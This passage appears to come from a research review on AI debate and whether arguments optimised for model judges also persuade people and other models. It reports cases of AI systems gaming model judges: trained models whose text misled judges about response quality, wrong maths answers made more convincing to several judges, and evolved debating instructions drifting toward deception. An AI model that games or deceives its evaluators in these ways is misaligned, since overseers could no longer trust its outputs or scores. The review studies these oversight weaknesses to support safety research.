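| 3 | Best of 4, with a prompt that encouraged more conflict | 170 |
| 4 | One draft, with or without refinement | 336 |
| 5 | Best of 4, with short or long arguments | 578 |
| 6 | Best of 4, then refinement | 318 |
| 7 | Best of 4, then refinement, with questions from the judge | 241 |
| 8 (test phase) | Best of 16 | 953 |

When people read finished debates, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all these experiments. It was already in this range in the first experiment, which used no optimisation, and it was 88% in the test phase, which used the most heavily optimised debaters. There is no sign that people became more accurate as optimisation increased.

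That isn't strong evidence of no effect, because other things changed at the same time. Each experiment needed new questions, since people remember a story they have already read about. The prompts, the word limits and the model that scored the drafts changed too. Accuracy was also already close to 90%, so it had little room to rise.

Experiment 4 comes closest to a controlled comparison because it tested GPT-4-Turbo with and without refinement on the same 16 questions. Accuracy in both conditions fell within the overall range, so refinement changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. If half of the 336 verdicts went to each condition, the margin of error on the difference was about seven points, so even a six-point effect would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

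Refinement was also a poor choice for this test, because it gave almost no advantage even with the judge it was designed for, which left little that could transfer to people. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques won only 50.4% of its debates against the single-draft version when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Best-of-16 would have been a better choice, as it appears to win about 60% of debates against a single draft.

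Testing directly whether that gain transfers to human judges would not have taken an unusual amount of human time. People could have read debates between GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts and GPT-4-Turbo with one, with each version defending the correct answer in half the debates. If people sided with the 16-draft version 60% of the time, about 200 independent verdicts would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they sided with it 55% of the time, it would take about 800 verdicts, fewer than the 953 that Khan and colleagues collected in their test phase.

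### Why people picked the wrong answer

An analysis of human errors gives some indirect evidence about exploits. The researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong verdicts in the test phase. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a wrong verdict could have several causes.

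| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The honest debater did not properly answer its opponent | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer required guesses beyond the text | 14% |
| The debate was confusing | 9% |
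| The judge relied on a false intuition | 5% |

Most errors in debates came from a weak case for the correct answer. Often the honest debater did not use a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. Some honest debaters repeated a quotation from an earlier round when they could have presented new evidence. In consultancies, by contrast, 74% of errors involved a dishonest consultant who quoted selectively and a judge whose questions failed to bring out the contradicting passage.

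The analysis of wrong debate verdicts has no category for judges who were misled by rhetoric or style, and false intuitions account for only about three of the roughly 57 errors. In the earlier New York University experiment, in which skilled people debated, dishonest debaters appealed to a false intuition in 29% of the errors. If selection by GPT-4-Turbo had given dishonest debaters a powerful trick that also worked on people, the researchers would probably have noticed it in these transcripts. They could not have noticed a trick that worked on GPT-4-Turbo but not on people, because they only examined cases in which people were wrong.

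The errors also show why best-of-N is of limited help to people. GPT-4-Turbo scores the drafts without having read the story, so it can recognise a quotation that looks convincing but can't tell whether the story contains a better one. If none of the 16 drafts contains the decisive sentence, choosing among them can't add it. A debater that learned to search the story more thoroughly would be more likely to find that sentence, which should persuade people as well as models.

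Some evidence suggests that part of the gain from selection carries over to human judges. Optimised debaters used more verified quotations on average than unoptimised ones, whichever language model they were built on. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. If GPT-4-Turbo tends to select drafts with more genuine evidence, and people also look for evidence, then selection should make the arguments more persuasive to both. But this is an inference from what people said about their judging, and the researchers did not test whether extra quotations changed human verdicts.

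### The dispute over how much the results show

When announcing their findings, the researchers said that people, like model judges, become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Their evidence was that human accuracy fell in the experiment with lower-rated debaters. The claim fairly describes the difference between GPT-4-Turbo and the two weaker models, but there is much weaker evidence that optimising debaters harder makes people more accurate. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 had very different ratings but produced similar human accuracy, and human accuracy showed no upward trend as the researchers optimised the GPT-4 debaters harder.

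Khan and colleagues are more careful on this point in the paper. In the main text, they report a relationship between ratings and accuracy only for model judges. Their section on human judges covers accuracy and confidence, and compares debate with consultancy. In the appendix, they present the lower-rated debaters partly as evidence that people and models have different preferences. The public claim assumes that a higher model rating always means greater persuasiveness to people, and this observation counts against that assumption.

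Readers of the announcement raised a different objection, that the abstract overstated the results. One pointed out that debates about a hidden story are a narrow test, because the judge is as intelligent as the debaters and only lacks information, whereas future judges may be unable to follow the reasoning even with all the information. The same reader had heard of failed attempts in other subjects and thought the paper had found a case in which debate works, rather than shown that it works in general. One of the researchers accepted the criticism and promised to revise the abstract. A later version limits the finding to QuALITY, but Khan and colleagues left the broader wording in the published conference abstract.

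The paper's appendix describes the failed attempts. When GPT-4 acted as both debater and judge, with the same information in both roles, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten benchmarks. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. These tests involved no people, so they limit the claim about truth but are not evidence about whether persuasiveness carries over. There has been one encouraging sign outside reading comprehension. Elasky and Nakasako report that choosing the best of four speeches was especially helpful to debate on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. They consider it speculative that training would improve debate further.

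Another reader was surprised that the researchers called their debaters "more persuasive" when they hadn't trained them, and thought this made the result much less general. One researcher replied that best-of-N is a good approximation of reinforcement learning. Another researcher said more cautiously that it approximates a moderate amount of training, and that real training could apply far more pressure and produce a wider range of ratings. The human results cover even less of that range than the model results, since the strongest debater people saw had an estimated win rate of only 60% to 62% against its own single-draft version.

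One of the researchers also expected that skilled human debaters would try strange adversarial strategies if they knew their judge was a language model. He said he would not be surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, because current models are much more vulnerable than people to such attacks. Sixteen drafts from a model trying to argue normally are unlikely to include many of these strategies, so the human trial gives little reassurance about a debater that has had thousands of rounds of training to find them.

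## Do people and model judges reach the same verdicts, and for the same reasons?

People and model judges agree more often after debates than after consultancies, but in the best-measured case they still disagreed on about a third of the claims. A lone advocate can persuade either of a wrong answer, and both can be overconfident. Model judges also favour longer arguments and sometimes trust quotations they should ignore, but the debate experiments have not properly tested whether people do the same. When people and a model responded to the same types of argument, people gave more weight to facts and the model gave more to emotional support.

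### How often they agree

The researchers who ran the 2024 human trial also gave a GPT-4 judge the human debaters' transcripts from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They reported that the model agreed with the human judges much more often on debates than on consultancies, but did not publish the figures.

Some of this difference may just reflect higher accuracy, because judges who are both right must agree. On questions with two options, two judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. At 60% accuracy, they would agree 52% of the time. Agreement is evidence of similar judgment only if it exceeds this baseline.

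*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides the numbers for such a comparison. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These people judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o arguing from reference sources. The researchers then reran each claim with GPT-4o as the judge. (They tested claims about climate change with model judges only.)

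After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of claims. Unrelated errors would have produced 58% agreement, so their errors overlapped more than chance would predict. The accuracy and agreement rates imply that when people were wrong, the model was also wrong about 47% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

After consultancies, people and the model agreed 52.2% of the time. People were right 60.0% of the time, so if their errors were unrelated to the model's, the two would agree 50% to 54% of the time for any model accuracy from 50% to 70%. The model's verdict on a consultant therefore barely helped predict a person's. One possible reason is that people and the model read different replies, since judges could ask questions in both protocols.

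Rahman and colleagues also gave the model judge personas that matched the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised its agreement with the participants to 64.7% in consultancies but left it at 66.1% in debates. When the debaters knew the persona, the model judge was right 78.5% of the time, much more often than the participants. A persona can therefore make a model judge more accurate without bringing its verdicts in debates closer to those of the person described.

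People also disagree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judge picked the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people made the same choice only 56% of the time, while the model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. If a share p of people prefer the more popular argument, two random people agree with probability

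p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 56% when p is about 67%. A typical person would therefore agree with the majority of a large group at most 67% of the time, slightly less often than the model did. The reported correlations imply a sample of only about 50 pairs of arguments, so chance could explain the difference. Still, a model judge may be a reasonable guide to a group's average reaction even if it often disagrees with individual members.

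### Preference for longer arguments

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges, the first of which was a preference for longer arguments. They noticed it when critique-and-refinement produced longer arguments that won more often, and they couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with the word target.

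Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because in a debate about a hidden story, a longer argument has room for more quotations, which help the judge. But the researchers report that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. In the main experiments, they therefore asked debaters for about 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

In one of the smaller human experiments, people judged debates with either short arguments (80 to 110 words) or long ones (300 to 350 words). Their accuracy was similar to that in the other experiments, but comparing short debates with long ones can't show whether people favour the longer side. Testing that would require debates in which one debater had a higher word limit than the other and defended the correct answer half the time.

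The only other human evidence is the judges' survey, which predates that experiment. Nine of the 16 said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Judges could find long arguments easier to judge without siding with them, so it is still unclear whether people share the model's preference for length.

### Position of the answer

The second bias concerns whether an answer appears as option A or option B. When Khan and colleagues had model judges read each debate a second time with the positions swapped, some verdicts changed. GPT-3.5 had the largest bias. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict depended on position, but in a quarter of these cases it was more than 98% confident both times.

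The paper gives two accounts of people's position bias. In a figure caption, the researchers describe it as minimal, in contrast to that of model judges, but in the accompanying text they write that people and GPT-4-Turbo have a similar bias, and that people's bias is larger when they see only the question. Both accounts could be roughly true if GPT-4-Turbo's bias in debates was also small, in which case the contrast is between people and weaker models.

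Newer evidence also shows that the effect of argument order varies widely between models. Carro and colleagues presented each debate twice, first with the correct side's argument first and then with it second. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

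The direction of the bias can change too. These small models favoured the first argument when both sides wrote simultaneously. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, the second debater had the advantage when the sides took turns.

Position bias matters less for transfer than length bias, because a debater controls how much it writes but not its position. As long as researchers randomise or swap the order, position bias mainly adds noise to the reward.

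### Overconfidence

Khan and colleagues compared the confidence of people and GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcripts. The model was overconfident in every protocol, while people were underconfident in debates. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured confidence. People could give an answer a probability of at most 95%, whereas the model's confidence was calculated from its output probabilities, which can get much closer to 100%.

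People were also overconfident in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy after both debates and consultancies, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone with no information who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancies.

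In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's average confidence after a debate was 68 out of 100, but they were right only 58% of the time. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 87, and it was right 90% of the time. The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so its values are not exactly probabilities. Overconfidence still doesn't reliably distinguish people from models. The judges in the 2024 trial had practised with feedback and passed a selection process, which may have made them more cautious than most people.

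### Trust in unverified quotations

The model judges sometimes accepted quotations that the checking program had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy and rewrote the judge's prompt to reduce it. They give no figure for how often it happened.

They did not test people for the same weakness, and their analysis of human errors has no category for believing a made-up quotation. The nearest category, in which the judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence, accounts for 14% of wrong consultancy verdicts. People also had few chances to make the mistake, because the GPT-4-Turbo debaters mostly used genuine quotations. Weaker debaters made up more quotations, and people found two of the weaker debaters less persuasive. That is consistent with people ignoring unverified quotations, but those debaters were probably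 worse in other ways too.

Another test measured how much the debaters' arguments affected the model judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they could present only arguments. The arguments evidently helped the dishonest side more. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people, so it isn't clear whether arguments mislead them as much. Most of the human judges said they relied mainly on quotations, but they may have been wrong about what influenced them.

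*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists other biases of model judges, such as being swayed by authoritative references and overlooking logical fallacies. People seem to have both biases too, but a shared bias helps persuasiveness transfer only if the same text triggers it in both kinds of judge. A citation that sways a model might look irrelevant to a person, or the reverse.

### The kinds of argument that persuade each

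Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) compared people and a model by type of argument in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They had one copy of Llama-2-70B try to convince another, which played a climate sceptic. They instructed the first copy to write arguments with a particular social quality, such as factual knowledge, trust, emotional support or humour. For each type, they ran 100 conversations and counted how often the sceptic said it had changed its mind.

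People then compared pairs of arguments of different types and chose the more convincing one in each pair. After quality checks, 2,016 comparisons remained. Apart from a baseline with no assigned quality, people and the model ranked the same four types highest, but in a different order.

| | Llama-2 as sceptic | People |
|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive | Trust and emotional support, each successful more than half the time | Factual knowledge, by a wide margin |
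| Factual knowledge | Fourth | First |
| Humour | Higher than for people | Lower than for the model |
| Conflict and appeals to group identity | Weak | Weak |

Training a debater against this model would reward warmth and reassurance over facts. Some of the gain in persuasiveness should carry over to people, since they also ranked those arguments fairly high, but a debater that put the same effort into facts would probably persuade them more.

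The comparison has two weaknesses. Breum and colleagues showed people only arguments that had already convinced the model, so their results can't show whether arguments that failed with the model would also have failed with people. The tasks also differed. The model played a sceptic and reported whether it had changed its mind, while people chose the better of two texts without having to change their own opinions.

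Debates about evidence may leave less room for this disagreement. In the COVID-19 experiment, debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or encourage empathy, according to two models that classified their arguments. But those debaters had not been optimised, and optimisation could increase the use of emotional appeals if the model judge rewarded them.

A model can predict which arguments will persuade people even if those arguments don't change its own verdict. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models on online debates that human readers had voted on. The models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at predicting which arguments would appeal to a person with given traits. Combining several models' predictions did better than people. A debate judge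 normally has to decide which answer is correct instead, so the result suggests that a model may be able to predict human reactions better than its verdicts indicate.

### Does debate correct people and models equally well?

Carro and colleagues tested people and models on the same set of debates between unoptimised copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people each read one debate or consultancy. The main debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group 80.

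Participants first chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They then read three rounds of argument and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = .028) but did not change significantly after consultancies (51.3% to 48.8%).

The model results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that narrowly missed significance (p = .068). The models' high starting accuracy makes it misleading to compare these changes with the improvement in people. Unlike the hidden-story experiments, this one used facts that models had probably seen in training, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

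The table separates the two kinds of change, using counts calculated from the published percentages. The second row adds two groups of people who answered the same question before and after a debate and then discussed it with others.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
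| People, three groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

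People abandoned right answers at least as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If people had started at Claude's 85.3% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to between 77% and 82%. If Claude had started where people did, at 41.3%, its accuracy would have risen to about 47%. People and Claude therefore got opposite results largely because their starting accuracies differed.

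This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same at a different starting point, which is doubtful. Many people who began with the right answer were probably guessing, and guesses are easy to give up. A model's correct initial answers are less likely to be guesses. The few questions that a model gets wrong may also be unusually hard. The 16-point improvement in the main debate group also seems high, since the average across all three groups was 10 points.

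Carro and colleagues tried to equalise the starting points by instructing models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which brought initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but barely changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The averages hide a difference between people who began with a false general belief and models assigned a false belief. After reading the debate, the people's accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this subgroup was too small for the change to be significant. The models became less accurate, with GPT-5.2 falling from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude from 13.1% to 8.1%. The model results may be weak evidence of how models revise real beliefs, because the instructions asked them to answer from the assigned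 perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and some models may have prioritized playing the part.

In the COVID-19 experiment, people started with higher accuracy. It rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate clearly outperformed consultancy for people with mainstream beliefs. Its lead was smaller for sceptics, and Rahman and colleagues describe that lead as not significant (p = 0.2) in the text but give p < 0.01 in a figure caption.

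Both experiments show that a consultant arguing unopposed can mislead people. The COVID-19 figures imply that people sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions. People who started with the right answer ended up with the wrong one about half the time when the consultant argued for it. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 as consultant, 44% of the people who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.

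In the hidden-story experiments, by contrast, consultants fooled GPT-4-Turbo much more often than people. Knowledge probably explains much of the difference. A model can resist a misleading consultant when it already knows the facts, but it tends to defer when it knows nothing about the story. So how closely a model's verdicts match people's may depend on the subject as well as the model.

### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel out

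Judges with similar accuracy can still differ in whether they make the same mistakes every time. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times with some randomness and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by four percentage points and removed 19% of the errors. Votes beyond the third didn't help.

Combining human verdicts helped much more. When the researchers pooled up to six people's verdicts on a question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that most human mistakes are particular to one judge, while GPT-4-Turbo repeats most of its mistakes each time it reads the debate.

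The comparison favours people in two ways. Each person read a newly generated debate, so pooling their verdicts also averaged out poor performances by the honest debater, whereas the model voted repeatedly on one transcript. Different people also vary more than repeated answers from one model. But this second difference exists in training too. A debater that faces the same model judge thousands of times can learn to exploit its recurring mistakes, and this will work on people only if many of them make the same mistakes.

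## Do arguments tuned to one model judge persuade other model judges?

Arguments tuned to one model judge usually persuade other models too, but this is weak evidence that they will persuade people. In the main experiment with trained debaters, a second model ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge did. In later experiments without an opponent, training against one model produced wrong answers that other models also accepted. An argument can therefore persuade a second model because it is good or because the two models share a weakness.

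### Training debaters on a judge's confidence

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama3-8B, a small open model, that can read a whole QuALITY story at once. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches (supervised fine-tuning). People wrote 564 of these in the New York University experiment, and the other 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater, which wrote 32 drafts per turn. GPT-4-Turbo also picked the best draft each turn, so Llama was imitating arguments that suited a model judge before it started training against one.

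Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second and final speech after reading both openings. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. The reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debate.

Preference optimisation needs pairs of speeches written for the same answer in the same situation. Arnesen and colleagues produced these pairs with branching rollouts. One side of each debate wrote two alternative openings, then two alternative speeches in the branch that followed each opening, which gave the judge four complete transcripts to score. The following example uses invented scores.

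| Opening | Second speech | Judge's confidence | Score of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 80% | 70% |
| A | A2 | 60% | |
| B | B1 | 50% | 45% |
| B | B2 | 40% | |

An opening's score is the average over the transcripts that contain it. The example yields three training pairs: A over B, A1 over A2, and B1 over B2. Because the opponent replies before the judge decides, an opening that invites a strong reply should score lower if the reply affects the judge.

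Standard DPO would record only that A beat B. Arnesen and colleagues changed the loss so that it also used the size of the difference. They converted the two scores, C₀ and C₁, into a target probability that the first speech is better:

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

They set γ to 7 for debate, which gives openings A and B a target of 85%, and two speeches with scores of 51% and 50% a target of 52%. As in standard DPO, they calculate the model's own preference, Q, from how much training has raised the probability of each speech relative to the starting model.

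Training minimises the cross-entropy between P and Q, −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q), plus a small term that encourages the better speech. If P were always 1, the cross-entropy would be the ordinary DPO loss. With this loss, near ties barely change the model, and a clear win stops changing it once Q reaches P.

The researchers also tried the logarithm and the logit of the judge's confidence as rewards. Models trained on plain confidence did slightly better, winning 59% of match-ups against models trained on the logarithm and 58% against those trained on the logit. Plain confidence also limits what a debater can gain from a judge that is already convinced. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to the reward, whereas a logit reward, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, has no upper limit.

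Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. There were four transcripts for every three pairs, so the judge had to give about 20,000 verdicts in total, three times the number of human judgements in Khan and colleagues' whole project.

### What the debaters and consultants learned

Arnesen and colleagues used 433 new questions to test versions of the debater saved at different points in training. The debater's win rate against the other versions rose from 31% after imitation alone to 67% at the end of training. The final version beat the initial one in 82.5% of their direct debates.

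These figures are not directly comparable with the win rates in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Here the two versions debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the version with the higher average confidence across both debates won. Averaging cancels out much of the advantage of having the easier answer, so a version that is slightly but consistently more skilled can win most questions.

The judge was also four percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the initial one (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the debaters had not trained on an answer key and the judge had not trained on their debates. The improvement was significant on both easier and harder questions.

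The researchers trained consultants in a similar way, but without an opponent. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and 50% or 52% of the time by the end (the paper gives both figures). The judge's accuracy did not improve.

The final debater used 96% more quoted words than the initial one. The final consultant used 70% fewer quotes than the initial one, although this trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first, even though it had been instructed to present new material.

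### The test with a second judge

To see whether these habits worked only on the training judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, with no special training, judge the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suggest that the debater learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultant learned features that mainly convinced the judge it trained against.

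Facing an opponent may discourage a debater from exploiting a particular judge's weaknesses, because a baseless claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one. In consultancy, where one model argues unopposed, the judge has no such comparison, so repetition and unsupported claims are more likely to persuade.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained debaters and consultants to give one speech each, then showed the judge two speeches side by side, one for each answer. Since nobody could reply, debates and paired consultancies looked the same to the judge and differed only in how the speakers had been trained. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to higher judge accuracy than every version of the consultant. The differences were significant except those with the final consultant.

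The judge was about as accurate after one turn as after two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the opponent's rebuttals affected its decisions. In this experiment, an opponent therefore probably helped by supplying competing evidence, which may be enough to discourage empty repetition but protects less against a misleading argument that only a careful rebuttal would expose.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 is not enough

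Each correlation is based on only a few versions from a single training run. With six versions, an observed correlation of 0.51 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9. The versions are also not independent, because each was trained further from the one before. If training steadily makes a debater more persuasive to both judges, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the judges respond to different features of its arguments.

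The debaters' win rates also covered a wider range than the consultants', 36 percentage points compared with about 15. A narrower range lowers a correlation when the noise stays the same. But this alone would lower the correlation only from 0.98 to about 0.9, so it does not explain the whole difference.

Another possible cause is that GPT-4o was not trained as a judge. Before its fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, and the fine-tuning was partly meant to remove this bias. If GPT-4o had a similar bias, it could have disagreed with the training judge about consultants for reasons unrelated to exploits. A tendency to agree with the speaker matters less in a debate, where both sides speak.

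The correlation also doesn't measure how much of the gain carried over, and the two judges are close relatives, since OpenAI made both.

No people judged these debates. The increase in quotations is some reason to expect a gain with people, because most of the human judges in the 2024 trial said they relied on quotations. But the number of quoted words doesn't measure whether the quotations were relevant or whether they helped the correct side more than the wrong one.

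### Choosing arguments with a different model

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo both to select the debaters' arguments and to judge them. In an additional analysis, they kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but had GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, select the arguments. The judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. The researchers attributed this to the two models' different preferences, since the argument one model finds most persuasive may not persuade the other.

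The result may instead reflect how poorly GPT-4-Base selects drafts. When the researchers tried to measure confidence with it, its position bias was so strong that it always predicted answer A. A selector with noisy scores would make best-of-N less effective for every judge, even one with the same preferences as the selector. Khan and colleagues also note that they reused the debaters' original ratings, although a different selector may have changed how persuasive the debaters were. Because the analysis measured accuracy, it is only indirect evidence about persuasiveness.

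Other results from the same paper suggest that the selector and the judge don't have to be the same model. When GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts and Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged, accuracy also rose with debater ratings. However, the ratings differed mainly because the debaters used different language models, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

The smaller human experiments also used different models to select the drafts, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct in one and GPT-4-Base in another. This did not obviously reduce people's accuracy in debates, but the experiments were too loosely controlled to rule out a modest effect.

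Claims that persuasion training generalises may concern new questions rather than new judges. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won over a model judge. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for these instructions than for instructions selected for helping the judge find the truth. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the experiment did not test the instructions on unfamiliar judges. Near the end of one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument. It would be useful to know whether that advantage depended on the judge.

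### Wrong answers that several models accept

The strongest evidence that exploits can transfer between models comes from mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Zhou then had the same model judge the answers without seeing the correct one, and used DPO to train it to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that was not used in training.

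After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of all answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training would have many errors to make more convincing. When the model could reason normally, about 84% of its answers were correct at the start, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

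Zhou then showed other judges the answers from before and after training. The first two columns of numbers below give the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one training run. The last column compares each judge's increase with the training judge's.

| Judge | Before | After | Increase relative to the training judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 100% |
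| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 35% |

Much of the gain carried over, especially to models from the same family. Gemma's increase may have been smaller partly because it started high and had less room to rise, but Llama had plenty of room and was still harder to persuade than the others. This suggests that training produced both errors that fool models generally and errors that work best on Qwen.

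Training also did more than select errors that all the judges already accepted. After training, Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama newly agreed in accepting 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the model's earlier answer to the same problem.

A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after, so most of its weakness was there from the start. Averaged over three training runs, the share rose from 44% to 65%. Given the judges' individual acceptance rates, the panel would have passed only about 24% before training and 47% after if their errors had been unrelated.

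Training with the panel as the judge made things worse. The panel accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 73% after. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, went from 56% to 85%. Satisfying several judges at once apparently pushed the model towards errors that were more widely convincing. Persuasiveness transferred well in this case, but the answers were no more accurate.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma, wrong answers became more convincing in only three of five runs. Qwen3-4B judged answers from two of those runs and one of the other two. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to more than 60% in the two affected runs, but did not rise in the unaffected one.

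As Zhou points out, these experiments are closer to consultancy than to debate, since no opponent argued against the wrong answers. An opponent might have pointed out the arithmetic mistake, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking in longer training. The experiments also had no human judges. People would probably notice the error if they worked through the problem, but might miss it if they only skimmed the solution.

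The same distinction applied to the models. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. It still accepted 72% when told only to recompute the answer. A judge can't use this safeguard in a debate about a hidden story, because it needs the debaters' help to work out the answer.

### Success with other models without good answers

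Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more extreme case in training on general requests. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then trained other models against those judges. A model trained against small judges that reasoned before scoring could also earn high scores from gpt-oss-120b. One such model did well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, even though the benchmark used different requests and a different scoring method.

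The model had learned to get high scores by avoiding the request and adding text that misled the judge about the quality of its response. Liu and colleagues found this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. Two additional judges had also rated the model as improved, although a human reader could see that it had not.

In this study, exploits transferred to the large judge, gpt-oss-120b, only when the judge used in training had itself been trained to imitate its reasoning. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the trained models learned to earn almost perfect scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. The same happened with reasoning judges that had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Testing with a closely related second judge may therefore be the least reliable way to detect an exploit.

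### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share many errors even without training against a judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with more answer options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

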